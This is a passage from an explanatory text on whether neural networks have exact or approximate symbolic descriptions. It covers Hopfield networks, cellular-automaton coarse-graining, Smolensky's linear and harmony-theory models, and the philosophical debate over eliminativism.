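In the version that Rosas and colleagues describe, all units update at once, and the probability that a unit turns on depends only on its input. The overlaps therefore determine the probabilities of everything that happens next. The overlaps with all the stored patterns are closed as a set, although the overlap with the kitchen pattern alone generally is not. A network of 1,000 units that stores ten patterns can therefore be described exactly by ten numbers. However, these numbers vary by degrees, so they are more like temperatures than symbols. The result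 also depends on the formula for the weights, and weights from ordinary training need not follow it.

Discrete labels work worst near the boundary between two basins. For example, a network might have 101 units that all switch to the majority value, just after noise has flipped each unit with probability 0.1. If all 101 units start on, the noise will practically never change the majority. If 60 start on, the probability of a change is below 1%, and if 51 start on, it is about 45%. All three states have the same label but different chances of changing it, so the label isn't lumpable. It becomes accurate if the network has time to settle before the noise arrives. Adding an "undecided" label would also help, but states near its boundaries would have the same problem.

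An attractor also need not correspond to anything people have a name for. A Hopfield network can settle into the exact opposite of a stored pattern or into a mixture of three stored patterns, much as the room network settled into a bedroom with a fireplace.

### Several symbolic descriptions of one network

The physicists Harald Atmanspacher and Peter beim Graben approached the same problem through what they call contextual emergence. In their view, a microscopic description supplies necessary but not sufficient conditions for a higher-level one. A context supplies the rest by determining which differences to ignore and requiring the resulting groups of microscopic states to be stable under the microscopic dynamics. For temperature, the context is thermal equilibrium. For mental states, they proposed looking for stable groupings of neural states.

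They also studied what happens when one system allows more than one grouping. For example, suppose a network counts from 0 to 5 and then starts again. One observer records only whether the number is odd or even, and sees the two alternate. Another records only the remainder after division by three, and sees 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. Both groupings are closed, but neither observer could learn what the other records, however long they watched.

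Atmanspacher and beim Graben call such descriptions incompatible. They suggest that rival vocabularies in psychology might be incompatible in this sense, which would explain why no one has translated one into another. Some groupings, however, produce records that eventually identify the microstate as precisely as one likes, and any two such groupings are compatible.

The consequences are milder for artificial networks. In the counting example, the two labels together identify the number exactly. More generally, combining any two closed groupings of a deterministic network's states gives a finer grouping that is also closed, because each label determines its own next value. A researcher who can read every unit can therefore use both descriptions at once. But the example shows that a network can have more than one correct symbolic description.

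### From network states to logic

Some researchers map network states to statements in logic instead of single labels. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) gives a general definition that covers many earlier methods. An encoding map assigns each network state a set of interpretations, each specifying which basic statements are true. The definition then combines the interpretations of the states the network ends up in. If every resulting interpretation makes a set of sentences true, the network is a model of those sentences.

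In d'Avila Garcez and Odense's simplest example, two units stand for the statements A and B. From any starting state, the network ends up alternating between both units on and both units off. They count these two states as stable, although the network never stops changing, and combine them into the sentence "A if and only if B". The sentence is true in both states but doesn't describe the alternation. A network can therefore correctly encode a sentence that gives no rule for the network's next step.

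Another of their examples does give such a rule. A small logic program states that A is true, that C is true if A is true, and that C is true if B is true. The network has a unit for each of A, B and C, plus a hidden unit that turns on if A or B was on at the previous step, and the unit for C turns on if the hidden unit was on at the previous step. If the alignment map ignores the hidden unit, the grouping is not closed over one network step, because the next value of C depends on the hidden unit. It is closed over two steps, because C then depends only on whether A or B was on at the start. One step of the logic program corresponds exactly to two steps of the network, so a researcher who compared them step for step would wrongly conclude that the rules did not fit.

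The logical approach also gives a symbolic reading of energy. D'Avila Garcez and Odense report a proof that every Hopfield energy function can be written in penalty logic, where each sentence has a weight and an interpretation's penalty is the total weight of the sentences it violates. For the three-unit network, each pair of units has a sentence of weight 2 that is true when the two units agree. The state 111 violates none of these sentences, while 110 violates two and has a penalty of 4, which is exactly the difference between their energies. The correspondence is exact for energies but not always for behaviour. The preferred interpretations in penalty logic are those with the lowest penalty overall, but a larger network can get stuck in a state whose energy is lower only than that of neighbouring states.

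All of this assumes a sensible encoding map. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out, any network could encode any set of sentences if there were no restrictions on the map.

### How often does closure occur?

Physicists have surveyed elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than neural networks, for closed groupings, but no one has done this for neural networks in general. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of on-off cells, each of which updates according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of *N*, assigned a symbol to each possible block, and tested whether *N* steps of the original automaton matched one step of a coarser automaton.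 They required an exact match from every starting state.

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a car moves right if the next cell is empty. If each pair of cells gets the label "empty", "one car" or "two cars", the labels follow an exact rule that reproduces the jams and the free-flowing stretches. Rule 146 looks random in detail, but if a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128, in which black regions simply shrink. Changing one cell within a block can alter the detailed pattern indefinitely without affecting the pattern of blocks. Microstates can therefore share a symbol even if their futures differ greatly, as long as those differences never change the later symbols.

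Israeli and Goldenfeld found closed groupings for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left with right or on with off. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, checked the count with a faster search over blocks of up to seven cells and found closed groupings for 236 rules. The other 20 were the same 16 exceptions plus rules 37, 91, 164 and 218, which they presume need larger blocks. The two results do not conflict, because Song and Grochow allowed only two symbols at the coarse level, while Israeli and Goldenfeld also allowed more. Song and Grochow left open whether the 16 exceptions have any closed grouping.

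Closure is useful less often than the figure of 240 suggests. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, but one of its closed groupings leads to rule 0, under which every cell turns off and stays off. The grouping works because rule 110 never produces a certain block of five cells. The grouping assigns 1 to that block and 0 to all others, so every symbol is 0 after the first step. This description is exact, but it captures only the absence of that block. More than half of the 56 new groupings that Song and Grochow list lead to rule 0 or its counterpart, rule 255.

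Closure was also far rarer in systems that were not built from a simple rule. With blocks of two cells, which have four possible states, about a third of the 256 rules had a closed grouping into two symbols. When Israeli and Goldenfeld generated four-state automata at random, only about one in 16 million did. They suggest that this is because the original rules are simple, and a short rule that applies everywhere also generates the behaviour of the large blocks. They support this with numerical experiments but could not prove it.

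We therefore can't assume the same high success rate for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of separately adjusted weights. But those weights aren't random. If the correct output depends only on which symbol a state stands for, a network that responds differently to two states for the same symbol will make errors, and training will tend to remove them. This is some reason to expect approximately closed groupings in trained networks, at least for inputs like those in the training data. A grouping may fail on other inputs, as the first unit did when the three-unit network was in the state 100.

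## For which of Smolensky's networks did a symbolic description hold?

In the 1980s, Smolensky took the equations for the units in several kinds of network and asked what equations, if any, the networks' concepts obey. The most favourable case for a symbolic description is a linear network, in which each unit takes the weighted sum of its inputs and applies no threshold or other nonlinear function. He analysed this case in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), which also contains the room network. In a linear network, patterns of activity affect one another by the same kind of law as single units do, so if each pattern stands for a concept, the concepts obey an exact law of their own.

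### Patterns that behave like units

Let *u* be the list of activations and *W* the table of weights, so that one step of the network is

$$u' = Wu$$

Choose as many patterns as there are units, making sure that no pattern is a combination of the others, and write them as the columns of a matrix *P*. Every state is then a sum of these patterns at certain strengths. If *c* is the list of strengths, *u* = *Pc*. Substituting this on both sides gives *Pc*′ = *WPc*, and multiplying by the inverse of *P* gives

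$$c' = (P^{-1} W P)\,c$$

The strengths follow an equation of the same form as the one for the activations. The matrix in brackets takes the place of the weights, and each entry acts as a weight from one pattern to another.

For example, take a network of two units with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let the patterns be (1, 1) and (1, −1). The state (3, 1) contains the pattern (1, 1) at strength 2 and the pattern (1, −1) at strength 1. One step turns it into (1.75, 1.25), which contains them at strengths 1.5 and 0.25. The strength of (1, 1) has fallen to three-quarters of its old value and that of (1, −1) to a quarter. The same happens from any other state, and neither strength affects the other. Someone who knew only the two strengths could predict them indefinitely without ever looking at a unit.

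Other patterns give a different law of the same kind. If the patterns are (1, 1) and (1, 0), the network turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.25), which is the sum of the two patterns, each at strength 0.25. The pattern (1, 0) therefore excites the pattern (1, 1) with a weight of 0.25, just as one unit might excite another.

The result is a theorem, so it holds for every linear network, but it also works for any complete set of patterns, including ones chosen at random. It therefore doesn't help identify which patterns stand for concepts. The strengths also vary by degrees, and the theorem provides only a network of concepts that excite and inhibit one another, without rules or structured expressions.

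Linear networks are also too simple for most tasks. Two linear layers in a row compute the same function as a single layer whose weight matrix is the product of theirs. A linear network can't even compute "A or B, but not both", because its response to A and B together is the sum of its responses to each.

### What a threshold does to the law

Suppose the same two units now set any negative activation to zero. If the network starts with the pattern (1, −1) alone, the weighted sums are 0.25 and −0.25, and the threshold raises the negative one to zero. The new state, (0.25, 0), contains both (1, 1) and (1, −1) at strength 0.125. In the linear network, (1, −1) never produced any of (1, 1).

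There is still an exact equation for the strengths:

$$c_1' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0,\ 0.75c_1 + 0.25c_2) + \max(0,\ 0.75c_1 - 0.25c_2)\right]$$

$$c_2' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0,\ 0.75c_1 + 0.25c_2) - \max(0,\ 0.75c_1 - 0.25c_2)\right]$$

However, the patterns no longer behave like units. The two terms in each equation are the new activations of the two units, so anyone using the equations has to calculate every unit's activation first. In a network of a thousand units, each pattern's next strength could depend on a thousand such terms. Describing the network by its patterns would then be exact but would save no work.

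Smolensky later wrote that complete and precise descriptions are generally tractable only at the level of the units. This wording allows for an exact law about concepts that is too complicated to use.

The threshold's effect depends on the network's state. In the example, the linear law remains exact as long as the strength of (1, 1) is at least a third of the magnitude of the strength of (1, −1), because neither weighted sum is then negative. The network always meets this condition after the first step, because its activations and weights are then all zero or positive. In a network with inhibitory weights, the threshold can change the activations at any step.

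### Damage and learning

Even in a linear network, damage affects patterns and units differently. Removing the second unit turns the pattern (1, 1) into (1, 0), which is an equal mixture of (1, 1) and (1, −1) at half strength. Every pattern that used the lost unit changes a little, but none disappears. Removing the pattern (1, −1) while leaving (1, 1) unchanged would require setting all four weights to 0.375.

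A network with one unit per concept could have the same law for its concepts, but losing a unit would delete one concept and leave the others intact. To predict what an injury will do, we therefore need to know how the units represent the concepts as well as the law.

Learning preserves the correspondence only for some choices of patterns. A simple learning rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, increases the weight between two units in proportion to the product of their activations. If the patterns are at right angles and equally long, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are, the weights between patterns change by a rule of the same form.

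A symbolic description doesn't hold if the patterns overlap. Suppose the network is trained once on (1, 1), with a learning rate of 0.1. All four weights grow by 0.1, so (1, 0) also excites (1, 1) by 0.1 more, although the network was never trained on (1, 0). Hinton and colleagues described the same effect when a fact about chimpanzees spread to gorillas. A law that treats the two patterns as separate concepts, each learned independently, would not predict this effect.

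### Harmony theory

Smolensky's harmony theory, presented in another chapter of the same collection, deals with nonlinear units. It mostly predicts how probable each state of the network is, rather than predicting each step.

The theory concerns what he called the completion task, in which a system receives part of a description and has to fill in the rest. A reader does this when identifying a word partly hidden by a blot, and a doctor does it when inferring a disease from symptoms. A harmony network has two layers. Each unit in the lower layer represents a feature of the situation, which is either present (+) or absent (−). Each unit in the upper layer, called a knowledge atom, represents a small combination of features that tend to go together. An atom specifies +, − or 0 for each feature, where 0 means the feature is irrelevant to that atom.

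Rumelhart and McClelland's collection illustrates this with pairs of letters. The atom for WA in the first two positions of a word has a + for "W in position 1" and "A in position 2", a − for the other letters in those positions, and a 0 for everything else.

Harmony measures how well the active atoms fit the features. For each active atom, count the features that match it, subtract those that conflict with it, and divide by the number of features it specifies. Then subtract a constant κ, so that an atom that fits poorly counts against the state:

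$$H = \sum_{\text{active atoms}} \text{strength} \times \left( \frac{\text{matches} - \text{conflicts}}{\text{features specified}} - \kappa \right)$$

Suppose there are only three features: W in position 1, M in position 1, and A in position 2. The atom for WA is (+, −, +) and the atom for MA is (−, +, +). Let both have strength 1, let κ be 0.5, and suppose the input shows a W and an A but doesn't specify the M feature. If M is off and only the WA atom is active, all three features match and the harmony is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Turning M on conflicts with the WA atom and reduces the harmony to 1/3 − 0.5, or about −0.17. Leaving M off and activating both atoms gives about −0.33, because MA conflicts with two of the three features. The state with the highest harmony is therefore the sensible reading, in which the first letter is W, not M.

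The units turn on and off partly at random, in such a way that in the long run the probability of each state satisfies

$$P(\text{state}) \propto e^{H/T}$$

*T* is called the temperature. At *T* = 1, the sensible reading is only about twice as likely as the same state with M on, but at *T* = 0.1 it is almost 800 times as likely. A run therefore starts at a high temperature, where the network moves freely between states, and the temperature then gradually falls. If it fell at once, the network could get stuck in a state that isn't the best, as a Hopfield network can. If it falls slowly enough, the network almost certainly ends up in the state with the highest harmony.

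The formula has the same form as the one physicists use for the states of a body at a fixed temperature, with harmony in place of negative energy. Unlike the careenium and Copycat, harmony theory uses the actual equations of physics and the theorems that come with them. But its temperature controls only how random the network is and doesn't measure any concept, so the theory needs something else to measure concepts.

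In harmony theory, the candidates for a symbolic description are schemata. In psychology, a schema is a body of knowledge about a familiar object or situation, such as what usually happens in a restaurant. In harmony theory, it is a group of atoms that fit one another and become active together. In one example, a diner gets a headache in a good restaurant and asks the waitress for an aspirin. The usual plan for restaurants doesn't include that step, and neither does the usual plan for headaches, which leads to the medicine cabinet at home. If knowledge consists of atoms, the diner can assemble a new plan from parts of both.

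A model of reading by McClelland and Rumelhart gave some evidence for this. When the model received the non-word MAVE, the units for MAKE, WAVE, HAVE and similar words stayed active and together helped it perceive the letters. An irregular string weakly activated many word units, but those words had too little in common to help. The model behaved as if it had a schema for MAVE, although no unit stood for it. Smolensky noted that such schemata could count as Hofstadter's "active symbols". Unlike the ant colony, they come with equations that determine when they form.

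In the harmony chapter, Smolensky assumed that the account in terms of atoms is always valid. He also assumed that an account in terms of schemata is a valid approximation for certain tasks, such as logical reasoning, but acknowledged that he had not yet worked this out explicitly.

### Ohm's law without a rule for it

The most detailed attempt to derive rules from a harmony network used a model of simple problems about an electric circuit with a battery and two resistors in series. A typical question is what happens to the current and the voltage across each resistor if the second resistance goes up while the first resistance and the battery's voltage stay the same.

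The feature units represent whether each of seven quantities goes up, goes down or stays the same: the two resistances, their total, the two voltages, their total, and the current. Five laws connect these quantities. Ohm's law, that voltage equals current times resistance, applies to each resistor and to the whole circuit. The two resistances add up to the total resistance, and the two voltages add up to the total voltage. The network represents each law as a set of atoms rather than an equation, one for every combination of changes that the law allows. For example, if both parts of a sum go up, the total must go up, but if one goes up and the other goes down, the total can go up, go down or stay the same. Each law allows 13 combinations, so the network has 65 atoms.

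The question above leaves four quantities open, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible answers, of which only one agrees with all five laws. In that answer, the total resistance goes up, so the current goes down. The voltage across the first resistor therefore goes down, and the voltage across the second must go up to keep the total the same.

During a run, the network's units change value hundreds of times, partly at random, which is nothing like this reasoning. Smolensky called each change a microdecision. As the temperature falls, groups of units settle. When the units for the current settle on "down", many microdecisions amount to one macrodecision, that the current has fallen. He compared a macrodecision to the firing of a rule such as "if the total resistance goes up and the voltage stays the same, the current goes down". The macrodecisions happened in essentially the same order as in a symbolic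 program that reasons forward from the given facts.

The symbolic description is exact only under idealised conditions. According to Smolensky, the network always gives the correct answer if the problem is well posed and it has unlimited time to settle. A physicist who saw only these answers could describe the network completely using the laws of circuits.

Outside these conditions, the network behaves differently from a system that strictly follows rules. Suppose the network is given a contradictory question, in which one resistance goes up, the other stays the same, and the total goes down. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, and a practical program might stop with an error, but the network settles into a state that satisfies as many of its constraints as possible. If a question gives too little information, the network still makes a guess, and if the temperature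 falls too quickly, it makes more mistakes. A description that consists only of the laws of circuits doesn't predict the network's answer in any of these cases.

Smolensky used linguists' distinction between competence, what a system would do under ideal conditions, and performance, what it actually does. In his view, the rules describe the network's competence, and its performance comes from satisfying many soft constraints at once.

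The circuit model therefore behaves in a rule-like way without storing any rules. This is less surprising given that its designers gave it every combination that the laws allow. Its features are fairly close to what a student would say about a circuit, such as "the current goes down", so they don't meet Smolensky's expectation that units should stand for something finer than everyday concepts. The model is not evidence that a network trained on solved problems would develop anything like these atoms.

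### Rooms as peaks of harmony

The room network of Rumelhart and colleagues has no knowledge atoms, but it has its own harmony function, which is Hopfield's energy with the sign reversed, plus each unit's activation times its bias. If we picture harmony as height in a landscape, the network climbs rather than descending as a Hopfield network does.

Suppose a network has two units, "oven" and "stove", with a weight of 5 between them and a bias of −2 on each, since most rooms have neither appliance. With both units off, the harmony is 0. With only one on, it is −2, and with both on, it is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. The harmony therefore has two peaks, one for rooms with both appliances and one for rooms with neither. If the input fixes "oven" on, turning "stove" on is the only way to raise the harmony.

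In the full network of 40 units, the peaks are the office, the kitchen and the other standard rooms. Smolensky treats these peaks as the network's schemata. Symbolic programs of the time often stored a schema as a list of slots with default values, so the entry for a kitchen included a stove unless something indicated otherwise. The kitchen peak works much like such an entry, since the network fills in a stove when the input doesn't specify one.

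The difference is that no connection in the network has a consequence by itself. Smolensky calls connections soft constraints because the others can always override any one of them. In the example, "oven" gives "stove" an input of 5 − 2 = 3, so "stove" turns on. If the input also fixes "toilet" on, and the weight between "toilet" and "stove" is −4, the total falls to −1 and "stove" stays off. Adding a fact has removed a conclusion, which can't happen in classical logic, where whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when more are added. A symbolic program can allow for exceptions, but its author has to provide a mechanism for them.

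A list of slots therefore describes the standard rooms fairly well but leaves out results such as the fancy bedroom.

### Conscious rules and intuition

Smolensky then generalised from these cases to the human mind. In *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987), he compares three systems: a brain performing a mental task, a connectionist network that models the task, and an ordinary computer running a symbolic program for it. He asks how precisely one can describe each system at each level, and he repeats his answer in a 1988 paper.

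| Level of description | Brain | Connectionist network | Symbolic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual, for intuition | left open | rough approximation | exact |
| Conceptual, for conscious rule application | left open | good approximation | exact |
| Subconceptual | good approximation | exact | not needed |
| Neural | exact | not needed | not needed |

An exact prediction requires a level at which an exact description exists, and can ignore everything below that level. For a chess program, that is the level of moves and positions. For a network, according to Smolensky, it is the level of units and weights, whatever the task. He expected descriptions of intuition in terms of concepts to have at least one of three limitations: covering only part of the processing, being informal, or holding only up to some approximation or idealisation. The account of the circuit model in terms of physical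 laws is an idealisation.

Smolensky used "intuition" to mean nearly all skilled performance, including perception, fluent speech and an expert's feel for a problem. A beginner following instructions step by step is consciously applying rules, and he described how a network might do this. Suppose a learner of English has memorised the sentence "if the subject is *he* or *she*, add *-s* to the verb". The network stores the sentence as a pattern of activity. When a suitable subject occurs, the part of the pattern representing the condition becomes active, and the network's memory restores the rest. The language system then interprets the restored instruction as if a teacher had spoken it.

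The approximation in the table is good because this process moves through a series of stable patterns, each of which corresponds to a sentence. It does so because the memory retrieves one rule at a time, and each rule's pattern has to remain stable for around a tenth of a second while the language system interprets it. The process still differs from a symbolic program in how it chooses the next rule, because the memory restores whichever rule fits best, even if none fits well.

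With practice, the network acquires weights that lead directly from input to output. Eventually these produce the answer before the memory retrieves the first rule, and the symbolic description no longer holds for the task. Smolensky thought this also explained why experts lose awareness of the rules they once learned.

Nobody had built such a network. Smolensky admitted that the language-processing part was not yet possible, and that most existing networks of the kind he had in mind did not interpret rules. The better grade in the table therefore applies to a design, while at least some working models supported the lower grade.

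One of those models, Rumelhart and McClelland's network for the past tense, had learned from examples. It was meant to account for why children often say "went" correctly at first, then switch to "goed" or "wented", and later return to "went". According to Smolensky, the young child knows only a few verbs, most of them irregular, and the connections that produce "went" work well for that small set. Later, the child learns many regular verbs, which create strong new connections that add "-ed". These outweigh the old connections until training adds further ones that cancel the "-ed".

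At first, "the past tense of *go* is *went*" describes the network correctly. This description later becomes false, although training never removed a rule. A symbolic theorist can describe the same change by saying that the network acquires a second rule, "add *-ed*", which temporarily takes precedence. The children's mistakes fit both accounts.

Smolensky also considered whether both accounts could be exactly right, with the symbolic one describing the system at a higher level, since a computer can simulate any network and a suitable network can run any computer program. He replied that when a computer simulates a network, its symbols stand for activations and weights rather than for concepts such as "went". When a network runs a translated symbolic program, the description in terms of concepts is exact, but the network merely implements the program and isn't the kind of system he was proposing.

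He conceded that if all successful connectionist models turned out to be implementations of this sort, his research programme would have failed. His claim is thus a hypothesis about how intuition works. Some networks, including the three-unit majority network, have exact symbolic descriptions, but they count against the hypothesis only if minds are like them. Smolensky said he was formulating the connectionist position rather than arguing for it, and he thought a substantial empirical test was probably at least a decade away.

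### The coffee in the cup

One reason the approximation might be rough is that the vector for a concept can change with its context. Smolensky illustrates this with an idea that Pylyshyn raised in a 1984 debate. The idea was to find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its vector for "cup without coffee" from its vector for "cup with coffee".

Suppose the units stand for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour", "upright container with a handle", "brown liquid with a flat top surface" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". The subtraction removes the container feature and leaves those of a hot, brown, burnt-smelling liquid that has a flat top and touches porcelain. The result represents coffee as it is in a cup.

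The same procedure gives a different vector each time for "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" and "man with coffee", since coffee on a tree, for example, is neither hot nor liquid. In a symbolic expression, "coffee" is the same symbol in all four phrases, and the words around it supply the context. Smolensky argues that in the network the context is inside the symbol, because it alters the activations that make up the symbol.

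The whole vector also divides only approximately into a part for the cup and a part for the coffee. The feature "brown liquid contacting porcelain" belongs to neither part, because it is present only when the cup and coffee are together.

"Coffee" can still be a useful symbolic label, because the differences between the coffee vectors may not affect which symbol comes next. Smolensky makes a similar point when he compares the vectors to members of a family. They have enough in common for the network to treat them alike in many situations, almost as if they were the same symbol. The differences may not matter when the network has to determine whether coffee contains caffeine, but they matter a great deal when it has to determine whether the coffee will spill, and there a rule about coffee in general will fail.

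The example is a thought experiment. Smolensky chose the features himself and noted that a real network should use finer ones. The example shows that a distributed code can make symbols depend on their context, but it doesn't measure how strongly they do in any actual network. It also leaves open how a network could represent which thing contains which, a problem that tensor products address.

### Gases and quantum mechanics

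Smolensky compared the relation between his levels to cases in physics, such as explaining the laws of heat by the motion of molecules. That explanation needs a different vocabulary, because a single molecule has no temperature. He contrasted this with the usual explanation of a game-playing program, which divides the program into parts that generate moves and parts that evaluate them. These parts are still described in terms of the game. The explanation switches to operations on lists only at the lowest level, and those operations carry out the game-playing steps exactly. In a network, much of the explanation comes from the change of vocabulary, because the units don't stand for the concepts that appear in the behaviour, and the laws for those concepts hold only approximately.

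But Smolensky did not expect the methods of gas theory to work for networks. He imagined asking a physicist for the paths of 20 particular particles in a gas of 10,000, with 10,000 different masses and 500,000 different forces between them. The physicist would assume equal masses and random interactions, calculate some averages, and suggest using a computer for anything more detailed. Questions about networks usually need the detail that these averages leave out, because what a network does depends on its particular weights. Smolensky thus accepted the main objection to Hofstadter's analogy but kept the part about explanation.

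Smolensky preferred to compare the two descriptions to quantum and classical mechanics. Quantum mechanics applies everywhere, while classical mechanics is a very good approximation for a thrown ball and a poor one for an electron in an atom. In the same way, he thought, the equations for a network's units always hold, while symbolic rules are accurate in some situations and misleading in others. He thought connectionist theory should explain when the rules are accurate, when they are misleading, and why.

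Physicists can do this in advance. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty for an object's speed, which depends on its mass and on how precisely its position is known. For an electron confined to an atom, the minimum is around 600 kilometres per second, so a classical orbit makes no sense. For a one-microgram grain of dust whose position is known to a thousandth of a millimetre, the minimum is less than a billionth of a billionth of a metre per second.

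Smolensky's theory has no general formula for how well a symbolic description fits a network. The linear theorem shows that in one class of networks, patterns follow an exact law of the same form as the law for units. Harmony theory gives conditions under which the circuit model always answers correctly. For any other network, the theory doesn't quantify "good" or "rough", and the only way to find out how well a symbolic description fits is to compare its predictions with what the network does.

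## If a symbolic description is only approximate, is it still true?

Suppose a symbolic description correctly predicts nine out of ten of a network's outputs. One could conclude that the description is false and the network contains no symbols, or that the description is true and the network is a little noisy. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this in the years around Smolensky's 1988 paper. They were mostly interested in human minds, but their arguments are about units and weights, so they apply to artificial networks too.

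### The caloric argument

In the eighteenth century, Lavoisier and other chemists explained heat as an invisible fluid, caloric, that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. Their theory made good predictions for many years. Then the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, made better predictions about more phenomena. It included no such fluid, so physicists concluded that caloric did not exist.

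Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, argues that symbols may go the same way. His commentary on Smolensky's paper makes roughly this argument:

1. If Smolensky is right, the exact laws of thinking hold only for units and weights, and rules about symbols are approximations that fail outside a limited range.
2. A theory is false if a more accurate theory with a wider range replaces it.
3. The things that a false theory mentions do not exist, unless the new theory contains something to identify them with.
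4. Networks contain nothing to identify symbols with.

It follows that wherever connectionist models turn out to be better than symbolic ones, mental symbols do not exist. Philosophers call this kind of conclusion eliminativism.

An approximate symbolic description is false in a strict sense, but it doesn't follow that the things it describes don't exist. Smolensky compared symbolic models to classical mechanics, and Stich replied that classical mechanics is false if quantum mechanics is right. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *NkT*, is false in the same sense because real gases deviate slightly from it, yet nobody concludes that pressure doesn't exist.

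Stich accepts that a false theory can be about real things. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but Ptolemy's theory was still about real planets. Stich admits that philosophers have no agreed test for when the things described by a rejected theory still count as real, and he calls his own verdict a judgment call.

Stich argues from how networks store information. Suppose someone believes that a hippie touched a debutante, then comes to believe that the hippie did not. A symbolic program can record this change by adding "not" to one stored expression. A network has to be retrained, which changes weights throughout the network. No identifiable group of units represents the hippie's action before and after retraining. Stich concludes that symbols cannot be reduced to units or to patterns of activity.

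However, a symbol could be a class of activity states even if no group of weights stores it. In the three-unit majority network, the symbol "1" stands for four of the eight microstates and follows an exact rule. Some networks therefore do contain something that symbols can be identified with, and researchers have to check whether the others do.

The history of heat also supports Stich less than he suggests. The kinetic theory eliminated caloric but kept temperature. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, themselves list temperature among the standard examples of successful reduction. Even caloric theory led to a result that physicists still accept. Sadi Carnot used it to argue that a heat engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the two temperatures it works between.

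### Would a match be a miracle?

Smolensky expected symbolic theories to survive. He thought a successful lower-level theory usually enriches higher-level ones by explaining where they succeed and fail. In his circuit model, for example, the account in terms of units explains why the laws of circuits fit the model's correct answers but not its mistakes.

This is a generalisation from the history of science, and caloric is an exception to it. A better high-level theory might also not use symbols. For example, the overlaps in a Hopfield network describe the network exactly at a level above the units, but unlike symbols, they vary by degrees.

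In 1990 the philosopher Jay Rosenberg objected that symbolic descriptions of networks would usually have no success to explain. He agreed with Smolensky about what it would take for symbolic theories to relate to networks as large-scale theories in physics relate to small-scale ones, but he denied that symbolic theories meet those conditions. A programmer designs a symbolic program so that its formal steps fit what the symbols mean, whereas a network's behaviour comes from partly random activity in a great many units. Rosenberg thought it would be close to a miracle if the two followed even approximately the same laws, unless someone had built the network to implement the program.

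Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, explains this kind of doubt. Like a neural network, a digital computer consists of small parts that are not themselves symbolic, but engineers designed its circuits to carry out a fixed set of instructions. A description in terms of those instructions therefore loses nothing about the computation. Training a neural network only reduces its errors, so the resulting network need not have a symbolic level.

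Touretzky nevertheless rejected the eliminativist conclusion, because he thought the task could require a symbolic level. If John enters a restaurant where Mary works, a reader expects Mary to bring the menu and John to read it. A network that understands such stories has to keep track of who is the customer and who is the waitress, whatever their names are. The networks of 1987 mostly classified or transformed patterns, and Touretzky thought these tasks were too simple to require symbols.

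*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more general reason why a match between a rule and a system's behaviour need not be a coincidence. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although no bird contains a statement of them, because evolution favoured wings that worked. Similarly, a system that adjusts itself may come to follow a rule because the rule is a good one.

This answers Rosenberg about outputs, but it does less to explain why the steps between input and output would match. Two programs can sort the same list correctly, one by repeatedly moving the smallest remaining item to the front and the other by splitting the list and merging the sorted halves. Someone who saw only the sorted lists could not tell which program had run. The circuit model's decisions largely followed the order of a symbolic program's steps, but its designers had built the laws into it.

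In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, McCarthy (1987), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, considered the idea that some thoughts need a sub-symbolic explanation plausible enough to explore. His own work pursued the contrary conjecture that even creativity could be programmed with symbols alone. He did not argue for this conjecture, and noted that Smolensky had not argued for the connectionist conjectures either.

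McCarthy gave a reason to want symbols. The room network receives only facts about a single room, such as whether it contains a stove, so it cannot learn that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. Adding this fact to a symbolic program takes one more statement, but McCarthy thought that adding it to the network might require an entirely different network.

A creative program written only in symbols would confirm McCarthy's conjecture and show that symbols are enough for creativity in a machine. But it would not show that symbolic rules are true of a trained network, which might produce the same ideas in another way.

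### Three kinds of network

The answer may also depend on the network. Mark Derthick and David Plaut divided networks into those that represent rules explicitly, those that follow rules without representing them explicitly, and those that do not follow rules.

Touretzky and Hinton built a network that works as a production system, a program that repeatedly finds an if-then rule whose condition holds and applies it. A symbolic description of this network is true by design, and Rosenberg exempts such cases from the objection.

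A thermostat turns the furnace on if the room is colder than the setting, and off otherwise. Touretzky points out that a single unit can learn to do this. Suppose the unit multiplies the setting by 1 and the room temperature by −1, and turns the furnace on if the sum is above zero. The rule is then exactly true of the unit, although the unit contains only two weights and no statement of the rule. If training leaves the first weight at 1.02 instead, a setting of 20 degrees turns the furnace on below 20.4 degrees, so the rule is wrong only between 20 and 20.4.

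It is harder to say whether the rule "add *-ed*" is true of Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network. The rule gives the correct past tense for many of the verbs the network learned. But a speaker following the rule keeps the verb and attaches an ending, whereas the network works out every sound of the past tense from the sounds of the verb. Two critics of the model, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, reported that it turned "mail" into "membled", a mistake that someone applying the rule would not make.

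The network also lacks information that speakers use. The past tense of "ring" is "rang" for a bell but "ringed" for police who surround a building. The network receives only the verb's sounds, which are the same in both cases, so it cannot reliably produce both forms. Pinker and Prince gave a similar example from hockey, where people say "high-sticked" and not "high-stuck". In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), McCarthy found the hockey example especially telling and complained that Smolensky had not dealt with related cases.

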